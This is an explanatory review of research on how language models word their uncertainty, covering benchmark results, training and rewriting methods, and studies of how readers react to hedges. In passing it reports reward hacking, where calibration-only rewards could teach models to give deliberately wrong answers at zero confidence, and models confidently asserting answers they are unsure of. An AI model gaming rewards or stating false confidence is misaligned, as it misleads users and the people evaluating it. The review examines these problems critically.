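Faithful hedging doesn't flag errors that a model makes consistently, because the model shows no uncertainty about them. Yona and colleagues still count these "honest mistakes" as hallucinations, though faithful ones, and don't estimate what share of errors they make up. Users would find them the hardest to catch, since the answer carries no warning and asking again produces the same reply.

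Yona and colleagues recommend testing whether a method has improved a model with a curve that plots right answers kept against errors made at every cut-off for answering. An improved model keeps more right answers at the same error rate, whereas one that only declines more often moves along its old curve. They propose the curve for methods that aim to eliminate errors, but it would also work for hedges if the cut-off applied to the wording. The count would start with plainly stated answers, then add mildly hedged ones and finally the most doubtful. The last point would include every answer, so redefining hallucination couldn't move it. If a model hedged every answer equally, the curve would have no points between no answers and all of them.

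### How hedged wording can hide an error

Such a curve is only as accurate as the grades used to draw it, and hedged wording can affect those too. A vague reply may contain nothing a grader can mark wrong. "Koror has often been described as the capital of Palau" is true, but most readers would wrongly conclude that Koror is the capital. A grader can address this by identifying which answer the reply commits to, and recording the reply as declined if it commits to none.

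The Brier score discourages vagueness. It is the average squared gap between stated confidence and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so lower is better. If readers take "may be" to mean 50%, a model that attaches it to every answer scores 0.25 however many are right. When 75% of the answers are right, a model that attaches "75% sure" to every answer would score about 0.19, and one that gave higher confidence to its right answers than to its wrong ones could score lower still.

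Some measures penalize wrong answers less when their wording is ambiguous. In *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026) object that the Brier score ignores how far readers disagree about what a phrase means. Their alternative measures how much readers would have to revise their view on learning the truth, and gives this more weight when readers agree about the wording. As with the Brier score, lower scores are better. In one comparison, a group of wrong answers scored 0.49, better than the 0.55 for a group of right answers. The wrong answers had ambiguous wording that conveyed 66% confidence on average, while the right answers' wording conveyed 45% with more agreement among readers.

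Yeh and colleagues consider this order correct because ambiguous wording creates weaker expectations. But a developer who trained a model to do well on the measure might teach it to be ambiguous. Their own method avoids this by adjusting only the average confidence that the wording conveys. It rewrites hedges and isn't meant to correct the answers, yet it improved calibration by up to 58% across five open models. Calibration can therefore improve while the number of false claims stays the same.

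A model can also avoid errors by giving less precise answers. If graders accept "in autumn" for a birthday, the accuracy of random guesses rises from 0.3% to about 25% with no gain in knowledge. The less precise answer may still be the honest one, and it may be enough for someone who only needs to know roughly when to send a card. To measure what the model knows, graders should score answers at the precision the question requires, and compare any less precise answers with random guesses at the same level of detail.

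A reply can also hedge the wrong claim. "I believe Palau is an island country in the Pacific, and its capital is Koror" hedges the true claim and asserts the false one, but a grader who labels whole replies would record it as a hedged error. Scoring each claim separately, as Yona, Aharoni and Geva do in their definition of faithfulness, reveals the misplaced hedge, but averaging the scores can hide it again. If nine safe claims are rightly asserted and the tenth is asserted just as flatly, though the model would repeat it only 20% of the time, the gaps between assertiveness and confidence average 0.08 and the reply scores 0.92. Reporting the largest gap in each reply, or the number of unhedged false claims, would be safer.

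Graders may also be lenient towards hedged answers. One might mark "It could be Koror or Ngerulmud" as right because it includes the right name, or treat "I'm not sure, perhaps Koror" as a refusal. On a 100-question test scored as right answers minus wrong ones, recording a wrong answer as a refusal adds one point, and recording it as right adds two. Leniency on the 20 hedged errors in the simulation could therefore add 20 to 40 points. The simplest way to detect this is to delete the hedges, have someone who hasn't seen the originals grade the answers again, and compare the two error counts. For replies that name several candidates, the grader needs a rule fixed in advance, such as grading only the first.

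### How often the newest models decline and err

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), a test from a company that compares AI models, measures factual recall in fields such as law, health and software engineering. The score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so declining to answer doesn't change it. When the test was new, only four of 40 models scored above zero, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*, and the best scored 13. By October 2026 the leader, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, scored 54, although Artificial Analysis had since removed questions that had become too easy.

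The shares of wrong answers below are the share of right answers minus the net score, except for Carbon's, which is calculated from its net score and hallucination rate. Shares may not add up to 100 because of rounding. The two versions of the test use different questions, so comparisons between them are rough.

| Model | Version of the test | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Net score |
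|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | Earlier | 56% | 40% | 4% | 16 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | Earlier | 55% | 22% | 23% | 33 |
| GPT-5.5 | Earlier | 57% | 37% | 6% | 20 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Earlier | 61% | 24% | 15% | 37 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1.1 | 59% | 5% | 37% | 54 |

In results from Artificial Analysis, Google's two older models differ by one point in right answers and 18 in wrong ones. Based on the simulation, a model with an AUROC of 0.71 that cut its errors that much only by declining to answer would have lost about 9 points of right answers. The newer of the two must therefore separate its right answers from its wrong ones with an AUROC above 0.71, or be able to answer more questions correctly, or both. GPT-5.5, which Artificial Analysis tested later, still answered nearly every question. Claude Opus 5 got more right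 than any of these three, and Artificial Analysis ranked it second at the time, but it was wrong on about a quarter of the questions. Artificial Analysis gave GPT-6 Astra a score of 44 on the earlier version, one point ahead of Fable 5.1.

Carbon's result bears on the conjecture that models can't cut errors without losing many right answers. If Carbon would get 68% right by answering everything, which is the highest accuracy of any model on this version, then out of every 100 questions it held back 9 of its 68 right answers and 27 of its 32 wrong ones. The formula for a yes/no hedge gives that choice of when to answer an AUROC of 0.86, and the confidence behind the choice presumably has a higher one. If Carbon could get 75% right, the AUROC of the choice would be 0.79. Carbon may therefore discriminate a little better than the range Yona and colleagues reported, but nobody can be sure without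 knowing its accuracy when it has to answer every question. It also gets fewer questions right than Fable 5.1, so some loss probably remains.

Artificial Analysis's "hallucination rate" can mislead because it is the share of wrong answers among only the questions a model didn't get right. The rate is 11% for Carbon and about 69% for Fable 5.1, although Fable 5.1 was wrong on only 22% of all questions. If Fable 5.1 learned the answer to every question it now declines or gets partly right, its rate would rise to 100% even though it made no more errors. Conversely, a model can get a low rate by rarely answering. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest rate on the new version, at 4%, but its absence from the top three net scores implies that it got fewer than half the questions right. MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate on the earlier version, at 1%.

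Partly right answers also count in the denominator of the hallucination rate, but not as errors. A model that gave vaguer answers such as "in autumn" when it was unsure of a date might therefore lower its hallucination rate and raise its net score, depending on how strictly the graders mark such answers.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards. It gives Mythos 5.1 a net score of 0.57, or 57 points, on the 600 test questions that Artificial Analysis (2025) made public, a tenth of the original set. The gap between this 57 and the 46 for Fable 5.1 could come from the questions, the safeguards or the grading. Anthropic grades each answer as correct, incorrect or an abstention, with no separate category for partly right answers.

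Mythos 5.1 declined to answer less often than its predecessor, Mythos 5, and gave more right answers and more wrong ones. Their net scores were so close that the difference could be chance. If each error had carried a three-point penalty, Mythos 5 would probably have scored clearly higher, so the choice between them depends on how much harm a mistake would do.

None of these grades records whether a wrong answer was hedged. The net scores therefore measure how well models decline to answer, and they would stay the same if a developer added or removed every "probably", as long as the change didn't sway the graders. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 addresses confident errors more directly. It reports "a surprising number of cases" in which the model confidently gave an answer it was unsure of. Opus 5 also hallucinated slightly more than Claude Opus 4.8, though it was more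 accurate overall.

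## Methods for making wording match confidence

When a model confidently gives an answer it is unsure of, as Anthropic reported of Claude Opus 5, its wording omits uncertainty that the user needed to know about. Developers can try to fix this by instructing the model, training it on examples, rewarding it for accurate confidence, or editing its answers afterwards.

Some methods fit the wording to the model's intrinsic confidence, meaning how consistently it would repeat the answer, while others fit it to how often such answers are right. Suppose a model wrongly names Koror as the capital of Palau 20 times out of 20. The first kind of method would have it state this flatly. If the developer knows that only 75% of the answers the model repeats this consistently are right, the second kind would have it say "probably Koror". Hedging this way softens the errors, but it also softens the correct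 answers.

### Telling the model to reflect

The easiest method is to add an instruction to the prompt asking the model to express uncertainty in its answer, which leaves the model unchanged. Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *MetaFaith*, tested this on 16 models and ten sets of questions, ranging from obscure facts to mathematics. They scored the answers with cMFG, which measures how closely the wording matches the model's intrinsic confidence, averaged over all levels of confidence.

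When prompts didn't ask for uncertainty, the models' average scores were between 0.36 and 0.54, and the models often sounded certain even when they were very unsure. The best short instructions raised the averages to between 0.50 and 0.62. No single instruction worked best for every model and question set. The researchers picked the best one for each combination after seeing the scores, so a developer who had to choose in advance would gain less.

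Liu and colleagues then tried twelve more elaborate strategies on five models, including worked examples, invented personalities, promised rewards and permission to use filler words. On three sets of factual questions, the plain instruction had scored between 0.56 and 0.60. The best strategy for each model scored between 0.64 and 0.66.

These scores look better than they are. If a model's intrinsic confidence were spread evenly from 0 to 1 and its decisiveness were random over the same range, the average gap would be one third, for a score of 0.67. Wording every answer as a fifty-fifty guess would score 0.75. A score of 0.66 therefore doesn't show that the hedges follow the model's confidence. When Liu and colleagues correlated each model's average decisiveness with its average confidence across the question sets, 14 of the 16 correlations were statistically indistinguishable from zero.

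Liu and colleagues' own method, MetaFaith, uses a second language model to write an instruction for the answering model. The master prompt for this second model calls for strategies from human metacognition, the ability to monitor one's own thinking. The resulting instruction directs the answering model to reflect on how sure it is and to express any uncertainty in its answer. The same instruction is used for every kind of question. Liu and colleagues report that this improved faithfulness by up to 61%, and that human judges preferred the resulting answers in 83% of comparisons. A 61% improvement on a score of 0.45 would give 0.72, which is still below the score a model would get by calling every answer a fifty-fifty guess.

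Liu and Cohan later tested an instruction of this kind on four models, with less encouraging results. It blurred the differences between hedging phrases and made each phrase a slightly worse guide to the models' confidence. For a small Llama model, the typical error in predicting confidence from the phrase rose from 0.16 to 0.20.

Simple instructions do somewhat better at separating right answers from wrong ones. When Tao and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to hedge if it was uncertain, its AUROC on SimpleQA rose from 0.76 to 0.81, and the average gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 0.48 to 0.34. A large Qwen model's AUROC rose more, from 0.51 to 0.70. The open model gpt-oss-120b reached only 0.56 with the instruction to hedge, but 0.73 when it had to state its confidence as a number, so it evidently had information about its errors that its wording didn't convey.

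Methods that make a model's confidence match its accuracy may not make its wording more faithful to that confidence. When Liu and colleagues combined the plain instruction with two such methods, SAR and FaR, cMFG scores fell from 0.51–0.62 to 0.10–0.29. They conclude that these methods harm faithfulness. Scores this low are hard to interpret, though, because even a model that asserts everything scores 0.5 if its confidence covers the whole range. Either the models hedged more when they were more confident, or their confidence covered only part of the range.

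### Training on the model's own disagreement

A developer can instead change the model so that it hedges without an instruction. Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, describe a method called Faithful Uncertainty Tuning (FUT). Its input is a set of questions without answers. For each question, the developer follows five steps:

1. Sample several answers from the model. Eikema and colleagues used ten.
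2. Split each answer into separate claims.
3. For each claim, find the share of the other answers that don't contradict it.
4. Look up that share in a table of phrases, which runs from "impossible" (up to 10%) through "possible" (40–55%) and "likely" (55–70%) to "certain" (above 90%).
5. Add the phrases to the claims and put the answer back together.

The developer then trains the model to reproduce the hedged answers. Suppose six of the ten samples give Koror and four give Ngerulmud. Each Koror answer agrees with five of the other nine, or 56%, and becomes "It is likely that Koror is the capital." Each Ngerulmud answer agrees with three of the other nine and is worded as "somewhat doubtful". The model trains on all ten, so it should still answer Koror about six times in ten. The method needs no answer key, but without one it can't teach the model that Koror is wrong.

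Eikema and colleagues tuned three open models with 7 to 13 billion parameters on 5,654 questions from PopQA, a set about little-known people and works. When instructed to express uncertainty, the models had cMFG scores of 0.55–0.59. Tuning raised the scores to 0.71–0.79 when another model worked the hedge into the sentence, and to 0.59–0.73 when a template added it at the end. The 13-billion-parameter model did nearly as well on two question sets outside its training data, scoring 0.76 and 0.77.

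A score of 0.78 is only slightly above the 0.75 for uniform fifty-fifty wording, but the tuned models did vary their wording. On PopQA, the 13-billion-parameter model used the whole range of phrases. About 73% of its answers included "somewhat doubtful" or a weaker phrase, and about 78% of its answers were wrong. The overall level of doubt was therefore reasonable, although this doesn't show that the model used the weakest phrases for the wrong answers.

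More than half of the model's answers used "impossible" or "almost impossible", as in "It is almost impossible that Roger Michell directed Two of Us." A person would read this as a denial, but the only evidence behind it is that the model rarely gives the same name twice. That justifies answering "I don't know" rather than ruling Michell out. A different set of phrases, with "highly improbable" at the bottom, scored slightly higher at 0.80, but a user who asks for a director has little use for a name labelled highly improbable.

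Tuning also made some answers less faithful. In the version with the hedge built into the answer, faithfulness fell most on questions where the model had high intrinsic confidence but now used too weak a phrase. Eikema and colleagues acknowledge that a tuned model can still be confidently wrong.

Fixed training examples also go out of date, a problem Yona and colleagues call the "bootstrapping paradox". Models rarely learn to express doubt from ordinary text, so developers have to train them on examples of hedging, but the right hedge depends on the model's knowledge at the time. Suppose the developer saves the examples about Palau and then trains the model on newer text, and it now answers Ngerulmud 19 times out of 20. Reusing the old examples would train the model to call Ngerulmud "somewhat doubtful" even though its confidence is now very high. The reverse can happen if a model has forgotten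 a fact that the examples present as certain. Examples with the answer "I don't know" also go out of date once the model has learned the answer.

FUT avoids this at first, because the examples come from the model about to train on them. To keep the examples current, the developer has to sample and label again after every substantial change to the model. Sampling and labeling took Eikema and colleagues 15 hours on one high-end processor, and tuning took another two and a half hours per model. That computing time is small for a research model that gives short answers, but it would grow with the number of questions, the length of the answers and the size of the model.

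### Rewarding accurate confidence

Reinforcement learning trains a model on scores instead of fixed labels. The model attempts a question, a program scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. Developers commonly train reasoning models with a score of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, which encourages guessing, as an accuracy test does. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) also had the model state its confidence, and subtracted a penalty from the score for inaccurate confidence. They call this reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR).

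Let q be the stated confidence, between 0 and 1, and let c be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The reward is

c − (q − c)².

The subtracted term is the Brier score. A right answer earns 1 − (1 − q)² and a wrong answer earns −q². If the answer has a chance p of being right, the expected reward is

p[1 − (1 − q)²] − (1 − p)q² = 2pq − q² = p² − (q − p)².

The term (q − p)² is zero only when the model's stated confidence q equals its true chance of success p, so the model does best by stating p, and its expected reward is then p². If it has a 60% chance of being right, stating 60% earns 0.36 on average, while stating either 100% or 20% earns 0.20. Since p² rises with p, the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

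The reward is also higher with discrimination, because answers with different chances of being right earn more on average than answers that all have the same chance. In the introductory example, both models get six out of ten answers right. The model that says "60%" every time earns 0.36 per question, while the one that says "80%" for half of its answers and "40%" for the rest earns 0.40, the average of 0.64 and 0.16.

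Both parts of the reward are necessary. If the reward consisted only of the Brier penalty, an honest answer with a 60% chance of being right would lose 0.24 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer given with 0% confidence would lose nothing. Damani and colleagues warn that earlier methods rewarding only calibration could teach larger models to give deliberately wrong answers in this way.

The form of the penalty also matters. Damani and colleagues show that a logarithmic penalty, which has no upper limit, doesn't reliably reward correctness. By calculation, if they had used one instead of the Brier score, a model with less than about a 65% chance of being right would have done better to give an answer it knew was wrong.

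Under RLCR, a model never gains reward by declining to answer. A refusal that counts as a wrong answer at 0% confidence scores zero, while an attempt with any chance of success scores higher on average if the model states its confidence accurately. A test that penalizes errors gives a model reason to decline when it is too unsure, whereas RLCR trains it to answer anyway and state how confident it is. The user, or a program that hides low-confidence answers, then decides what to do with an answer at 10% confidence.

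Damani and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, each requiring information from two passages. They removed one or both passages from some questions so that the model could not always find the answer. They tested it on similar questions and on six other sets covering trivia, mathematics, science and common sense. In the table, the calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy.

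| Training | Right, HotpotQA | AUROC | Calibration error | Right, other sets | AUROC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Reward for right answers only | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.68 | 0.21 |

On HotpotQA, RLCR nearly eliminated the calibration error and made the stated confidence informative, whereas confidence under the ordinary reward didn't separate right answers from wrong ones at all. On unfamiliar questions, RLCR's AUROC was almost as high, but its calibration error was seven times as large. When the researchers trained on mathematics instead, RLCR reached an AUROC of 0.67 on mathematics problems, below the 0.78 of a separate model trained to judge the answers.

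The reward reduced calibration error much more than asking the model to think about its uncertainty did. When Damani and colleagues asked the ordinarily trained model to analyse its uncertainty before stating its confidence, its calibration error on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model's error was 0.09 without the analysis and 0.03 with it, though the analysis more than doubled the length of the output.

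Because the program scores each attempt as the model makes it, the target for the model's stated confidence changes with its ability. Damani and colleagues suggest this may be one reason the stated confidence carried over to new questions. On unfamiliar questions, however, the model's confidence in mutually exclusive answers often added up to more than 100%. For example, it might say 70% for Koror on one attempt and 60% for Ngerulmud on the next.

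RLCR also produces numbers, which someone has to turn into words for users to see hedges. That step seems manageable, since Eikema and colleagues trained a version of their model to predict its own consistency as a number, and it scored about as well as the versions that used phrases.

A successor, *RL-ARC* (2026), builds on a reward of the same form and also uses the confidence the model states during its reasoning, not only at the end. This may help with the loose connection Gani and colleagues found between how hesitant a model's reasoning sounds and how sure the model is. The stated goal is better calibration "without substantially sacrificing accuracy", which allows for some loss of accuracy.

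### Rewriting a finished answer

Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration (RALC), the method of Yeh and colleagues, edits a model's answers without changing the model. It begins with a dictionary of hedging phrases collected from three commercial models. Yeh and colleagues had another model insert each phrase into statements that nobody could verify, so that only the wording would affect how confident the statements sounded. In place of human readers, three small language models then rated each statement three times.

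The ratings for each phrase form a distribution of perceived confidence. Its mean shows how sure the phrase sounds, and its width shows how much readers disagree. Two phrases might both average 60%, with nearly everyone rating one close to 60% while ratings of the other range from 30% to 90%.

RALC first estimates how confident an answer should sound. The estimate can come from the answer's wording, from the probabilities the model gave to its words, or from the agreement among 20 sampled answers. A correction curve, fitted to answers already marked right or wrong, then adjusts the estimate. RALC looks up the five phrases whose distributions are closest to the adjusted estimate, and an editing model uses them to rewrite the answer.

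The correction can fix a model that is too sure overall, but it leaves the answers in the same order of confidence. Discrimination can improve only if the starting estimate identifies errors better than the original wording does, which is presumably why agreement among samples worked best. Starting from that agreement, RALC cut the calibration error of the wording by 45–59% when the correction curve came from the same question set, and by 30–62% when it came from a different one.

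When Yeh and colleagues gave the editing model the target distribution without the dictionary of phrases, it preserved the content equally well but matched the intended confidence less closely. This fits Cerda-Mardini and colleagues' finding that models struggle to put distributions into words.

RALC needs at least a few hundred marked answers to fit the curve, and using the best signal requires generating 20 answers for each one the user sees. The tests also favour the method, since the models that rated the phrases for the dictionary also rated how confident the rewritten answers sounded. Yeh and colleagues checked these ratings against human ones, but a phrase could still match the intended confidence better by the three models' ratings than by a person's.

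The editor may also change more than the tone. Yeh and colleagues measured this with a program that checks whether the new text follows from the old. A rewrite gets full credit if it does and half credit if it neither follows from the old text nor contradicts it, so an editor could add an unsupported detail and still earn half credit. A safer design would compare the names, dates and figures in the two versions and reject any rewrite in which they differ.

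### One hedge for each claim

A biography or a medical explanation can contain dozens of claims, and a hedge at the top doesn't show which are doubtful. Band and colleagues addressed this in *Linguistic calibration of long-form generations* (2024). As Eikema and colleagues describe it, the method had a language model summarise several sampled answers, so that the hedges in the summary reflected how much the samples agreed. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning then made the hedges better match how often the claims were right.

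Later researchers have made more progress in measuring hedges claim by claim than in teaching models to hedge that way. Liu and colleagues treat "Obama is an American politician, possibly born in 1961" as two claims with different levels of decisiveness. FUT includes a step for splitting answers into claims, but Eikema and colleagues skipped it when making their training data because at least 98% of the answers contained only one claim. RLCR attaches one number to a whole answer, and RALC fits one distribution to a whole response.

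Sampling is less reliable for long answers because samples differ in what they mention. Suppose a biography says that its subject studied in Vienna, and none of the other 20 samples says where she studied. FUT counts only contradictions, so the claim would get full confidence and the word "certain", even if the model had made it up. Liu and colleagues instead check whether each sample supports the claim, so it would get a low score even if it was true and the other samples had left it out. The developer could avoid both mistakes by turning the claim into a question, such as "Where did she study?", and sampling answers to that question.

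Checking every claim also costs more. Eikema and colleagues paid about $25 to have GPT-5 judge roughly 1,000 short answers against 20 samples each. Answers with ten claims each would need ten times as many comparisons. A company could afford this when making training data, but perhaps not for every reply, which is a reason to train the model to hedge instead of measuring its confidence each time.

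### Whether the answers themselves get better

Prompting, FUT and RALC are meant to change how an answer sounds without changing its content. Eikema and colleagues measured the accuracy of OLMo2 13B, the largest model they tuned, with an ordinary prompt, with an instruction to express uncertainty, and after FUT.

| Version of OLMo2 13B | PopQA | Natural Questions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 23.6% | 44.7% | 66.1% |
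| Instruction to express uncertainty | 24.9% | 48.0% | 69.2% |
| FUT, hedge woven in | 21.9% | 41.4% | 65.7% |
| FUT, hedge at the end | 23.1% | 41.1% | 64.9% |

The instruction seems to raise accuracy and the tuning seems to lower it, but both effects are uncertain because an answer counted as right if the correct name appeared anywhere in it. A model that hedges by mentioning a second candidate therefore has a better chance of being marked right. "It is almost impossible that Ngerulmud is the capital" would also count as right.

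A second test suggests that tuning changed the answers very little. Eikema and colleagues sampled 20 answers per question from the original model and 20 from the tuned one, grouped them by meaning, and compared how often each meaning came up. The two models' answers differed about as little as two batches from the original model did. So the tuned model was wrong about as often as the original, but its wrong answers were now mostly hedged.

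RLCR changes the model's claims, mostly through its reward for right answers. Damani and colleagues say that their method improves both accuracy and calibration, which is true compared with the untrained model. Compared with training that rewarded only right answers, the added confidence penalty had no consistent effect on accuracy. Accuracy was 0.2 to 1.6 points lower on HotpotQA, on mathematics, and on other subjects after training on mathematics, but 2.3 points higher on other subjects after training on HotpotQA.

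One version of RLCR did lose accuracy. Before the reinforcement learning on mathematics, Damani and colleagues fine-tuned the model on 500 examples of uncertainty analysis written by DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model. This version had the best calibration, so a developer who looked only at calibration would have chosen it. But its accuracy on subjects other than mathematics was 43.8%, compared with 52.5% for ordinary training and 47.8% for the untrained model. The researchers suspect that the fine-tuning made the model forget some of what it had learned.

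RALC isn't designed to correct the answers it rewrites. In the tests by Yeh and colleagues, it rewrote the first answer in the largest group of similar samples. Choosing the most common answer can be more accurate than taking a single sample, so a product built this way might make fewer errors, but because of the sampling rather than the rewriting.

A model can correct some of its answers by using its confidence to choose between several attempts. Suppose a model is asked five times for the capital of Palau, and answers Koror three times at 30% confidence and Ngerulmud, the correct answer, twice at 60%. A simple majority vote chooses Koror. If each vote is weighted by its confidence, Ngerulmud wins by 1.2 to 0.9. Damani and colleagues found that, on average over seven question sets, this weighted vote was more accurate than either a simple majority vote or picking the single most confident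 answer. The method works only if at least one attempt gives the right answer, and the model has to answer each question several times.

Yona and colleagues argue that access to search removes the need for a model to store every fact but creates a control problem, because the model has to decide when to search and whether to rely on the results. They cite evidence that current search agents look things up far more than necessary. Tests that mark only the final answer don't reveal this, since an agent can score well by searching for everything. They therefore propose using the model's uncertainty to determine when it searches.

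Yona and colleagues don't test this argument about how to design such systems. Its value depends on how much effort a search takes. In the hundred-answer example, if searches find every error, searching on just the 40 answers with a good hedge is better than searching on all 100 only when a search takes more than a third as much effort as a check by the user.

Yona and colleagues also suggest penalizing an agent for trusting a source that conflicts with its existing knowledge, even if its final answer is right. This would protect the agent from unreliable websites, but it could also entrench old errors. For example, a model that has high confidence that Koror is still Palau's capital should defer to the Palauan government's website.

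If only doubt could trigger a search, such a model would not search, and a second attempt would produce Koror again. Yona and colleagues criticise agents that use fixed rules about the type of question to decide whether to search. But a fixed rule to look up anything that can change, such as a country's seat of government, would catch this error.

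## What readers do with hedged answers

A hedge doesn't change the answer, so any benefit has to come from what the reader does next. Experiments on people measure trust (what they think of a system and whether they want to use it), reliance (whether they go along with its answers) or accuracy (whether their own final answers are right). These can change separately. For example, a reader who becomes suspicious of every answer relies on the system less, but she is no more accurate if she rejects right answers as readily as wrong ones.

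To test whether hedges help people find errors, researchers have to hedge wrong answers more often than right ones. If they place hedges at random, they learn only how people react to uncertain wording.

### Medical questions with hedges at random

*I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) tested 404 people in the United States on eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Everyone could search the web, and three of the four groups also saw an AI answer to each question. The researchers adapted these answers from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing and attributed them to a fictional search engine. Four of the eight answers were wrong. One group saw the answers without hedges. In the second group, half of the answers opened with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me", and in the third, half opened with an impersonal one such as "It's not clear, but it seems like".

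Kim and colleagues chose which answers to hedge at random for each participant, so that they could compare right and wrong answers with and without a hedge. A hedged answer was therefore no more likely to be wrong than a plain one, and a participant who knew this would have had no reason to doubt it more.

Participants who saw first-person hedges still agreed with the system less often than those who saw no hedges (74.8% compared with 80.9%) and were more accurate (72.8% compared with 63.9%). Both differences were statistically significant. Impersonal hedges had smaller effects in the same direction (77.6% agreement and 67.9% accuracy), which could be due to chance.

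Poelitz and colleagues later wrote that hedges in this experiment reduced acceptance without improving accuracy, which contradicts the original result. The mistake may come from a different comparison in the original paper. Within the first-person group, people were right about as often when the answer was hedged (75.7%) as when it was plain (73.6%).

An exploratory analysis helps explain how random hedges could raise accuracy. The figures are the share of participants' own final answers that were right.

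| What participants saw | When the system was right | When the system was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI answer | 77.9% | 64.7% |
| Plain answer, group without hedges | 88.5% | 33.0% |
| Plain answer, first-person group | 92.2% | 43.6% |
| Hedged answer, first-person group | 89.2% | 52.0% |
| Plain answer, impersonal group | 94.8% | 32.8% |
| Hedged answer, impersonal group | 83.1% | 48.0% |

First-person hedges raised readers' accuracy by 8.4 points when the answer was wrong and lowered it by 3 points when the answer was right. Half of the system's answers were wrong, so the gain outweighed the loss. These figures imply that a first-person hedge improves accuracy only when the answer is more than about 26% likely to be wrong, and an impersonal hedge only when it is more than about 43% likely to be wrong. If a model were wrong 10% of the time and hedged at random, the hedges would probably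 make its readers less accurate.

People in the first-person group also did better on unhedged wrong answers (43.6%, compared with 33.0% in the group that saw no hedges). Seeing doubt in some answers may have made them more careful with all of them. However, Kim and colleagues did not test this difference, and the impersonal group showed no similar improvement.

First-person hedges reduced overreliance but did not eliminate it. After seeing a wrong answer with such a hedge, people were right 52.0% of the time, compared with 64.7% on the same questions for people who had seen no AI answer.

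Hedging had mixed effects on trust. Participants in all three AI groups rated the system's competence and honesty about the same, but those who saw first-person hedges were less willing to use it, at 2.91 on a five-point scale compared with 3.25 without hedges and 3.36 with impersonal ones. One of them found it "very non-committal in its answers". The wording that helped people most also made them least willing to use the system, which gives companies a reason to avoid that wording.

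Kim and colleagues asked the 186 people who had seen hedges why the system used them. Most (102) thought it had been unable to answer that particular question, for example because its sources conflicted. Ten thought the question itself was hard. A few thought the system hedged "to absolve it of responsibility in the event it is wrong." Readers who believe this have little reason to use hedges to decide which answers to check.

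### What people assume when nothing is said about confidence

Most answers carry no hedge, so the usual baseline for a hedged answer is the confidence people read into an unhedged one. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) compared that confidence with the model's own. In their first experiment, 122 people each read 40 answers with explanations and estimated how likely each answer was to be right. The answers came from GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 on multiple-choice exam questions, and from a version of GPT-4o on trivia. The researchers calculated the model's confidence from the probabilities it assigned to possible answers. Participants never saw these probabilities.

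Steyvers and colleagues define the calibration gap as how much worse calibrated people's estimates of an answer's reliability are than the model's own confidence. The gap was large for all three models, and on the exam questions people mostly thought the answers more reliable than they were. The discrimination gap is how much worse people's estimates are than the model's confidence at separating right answers from wrong ones. The models' confidence had an AUROC between 0.75 and 0.78, while people's estimates scored between 0.59 and 0.60, not far above chance, so hardly any of the models' usable information about their own errors reached readers.

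In a second experiment, 179 people saw explanations of three lengths. Longer explanations made them more confident in the answers but no better at judging whether the answers were correct. For GPT-3.5, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34, while the shortest version gave only the answer and the model's level of confidence, in about nine words. Participants' AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the shortest version. A hedge may therefore do less to lower readers' confidence when several fluent paragraphs follow it.

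Poelitz and colleagues found the same habit in their puzzle task. On average, participants who read an AI partner's ordinary messages gave its moves a 78% chance of being right, but only about 36% were. They rated right and wrong moves almost identically.

People may also be less willing to leave a question open when they can consult an AI system. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports experiments in which the option of consulting an AI tool nearly eliminated participants' willingness to suspend judgment. This held in a study of 310 people for which the researchers had prepared only wrong AI answers. Putting money at stake did not restore that willingness, and AI advice nearly doubled people's confidence. A hedge gives readers a reason to say "I don't know yet", but these participants rarely did so once they had a tool to ask.

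### Tying the wording to the model's confidence

In their second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues also varied the wording by opening each explanation with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". These phrases strongly affected people's confidence. But the researchers spread them evenly over the questions, so a participant could see "I am sure" on an answer in which the model had very little confidence.

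They then simulated a model whose wording matched its confidence. Their rule assigned "not sure" to answers with low model confidence, "somewhat sure" to those with medium confidence and "sure" to the rest. They kept only the ratings in which the participant had happened to see the phrase that the rule would have chosen. In these ratings, both gaps were much narrower than with the models' default explanations.

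This is good evidence that people can use well-matched wording, but no participant saw a model that used it throughout. Each saw a mixture of answers in which the phrases did not indicate accuracy, so they could not learn to rely on them. A real model with well-matched wording might therefore do better than the simulation, or it might do worse, because Steyvers and colleagues tuned the rule's cut-offs on the same data. They report that other cut-offs gave similar results.

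On the exam questions, participants also chose their own answer after reading the model's. Matching the wording to the model's confidence helped them judge the model's answers but did not make their own more accurate. The questions were too specialised for them. Across the multiple-choice experiments, they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right in 33% of cases, and the model's answer would have been right in 39%.

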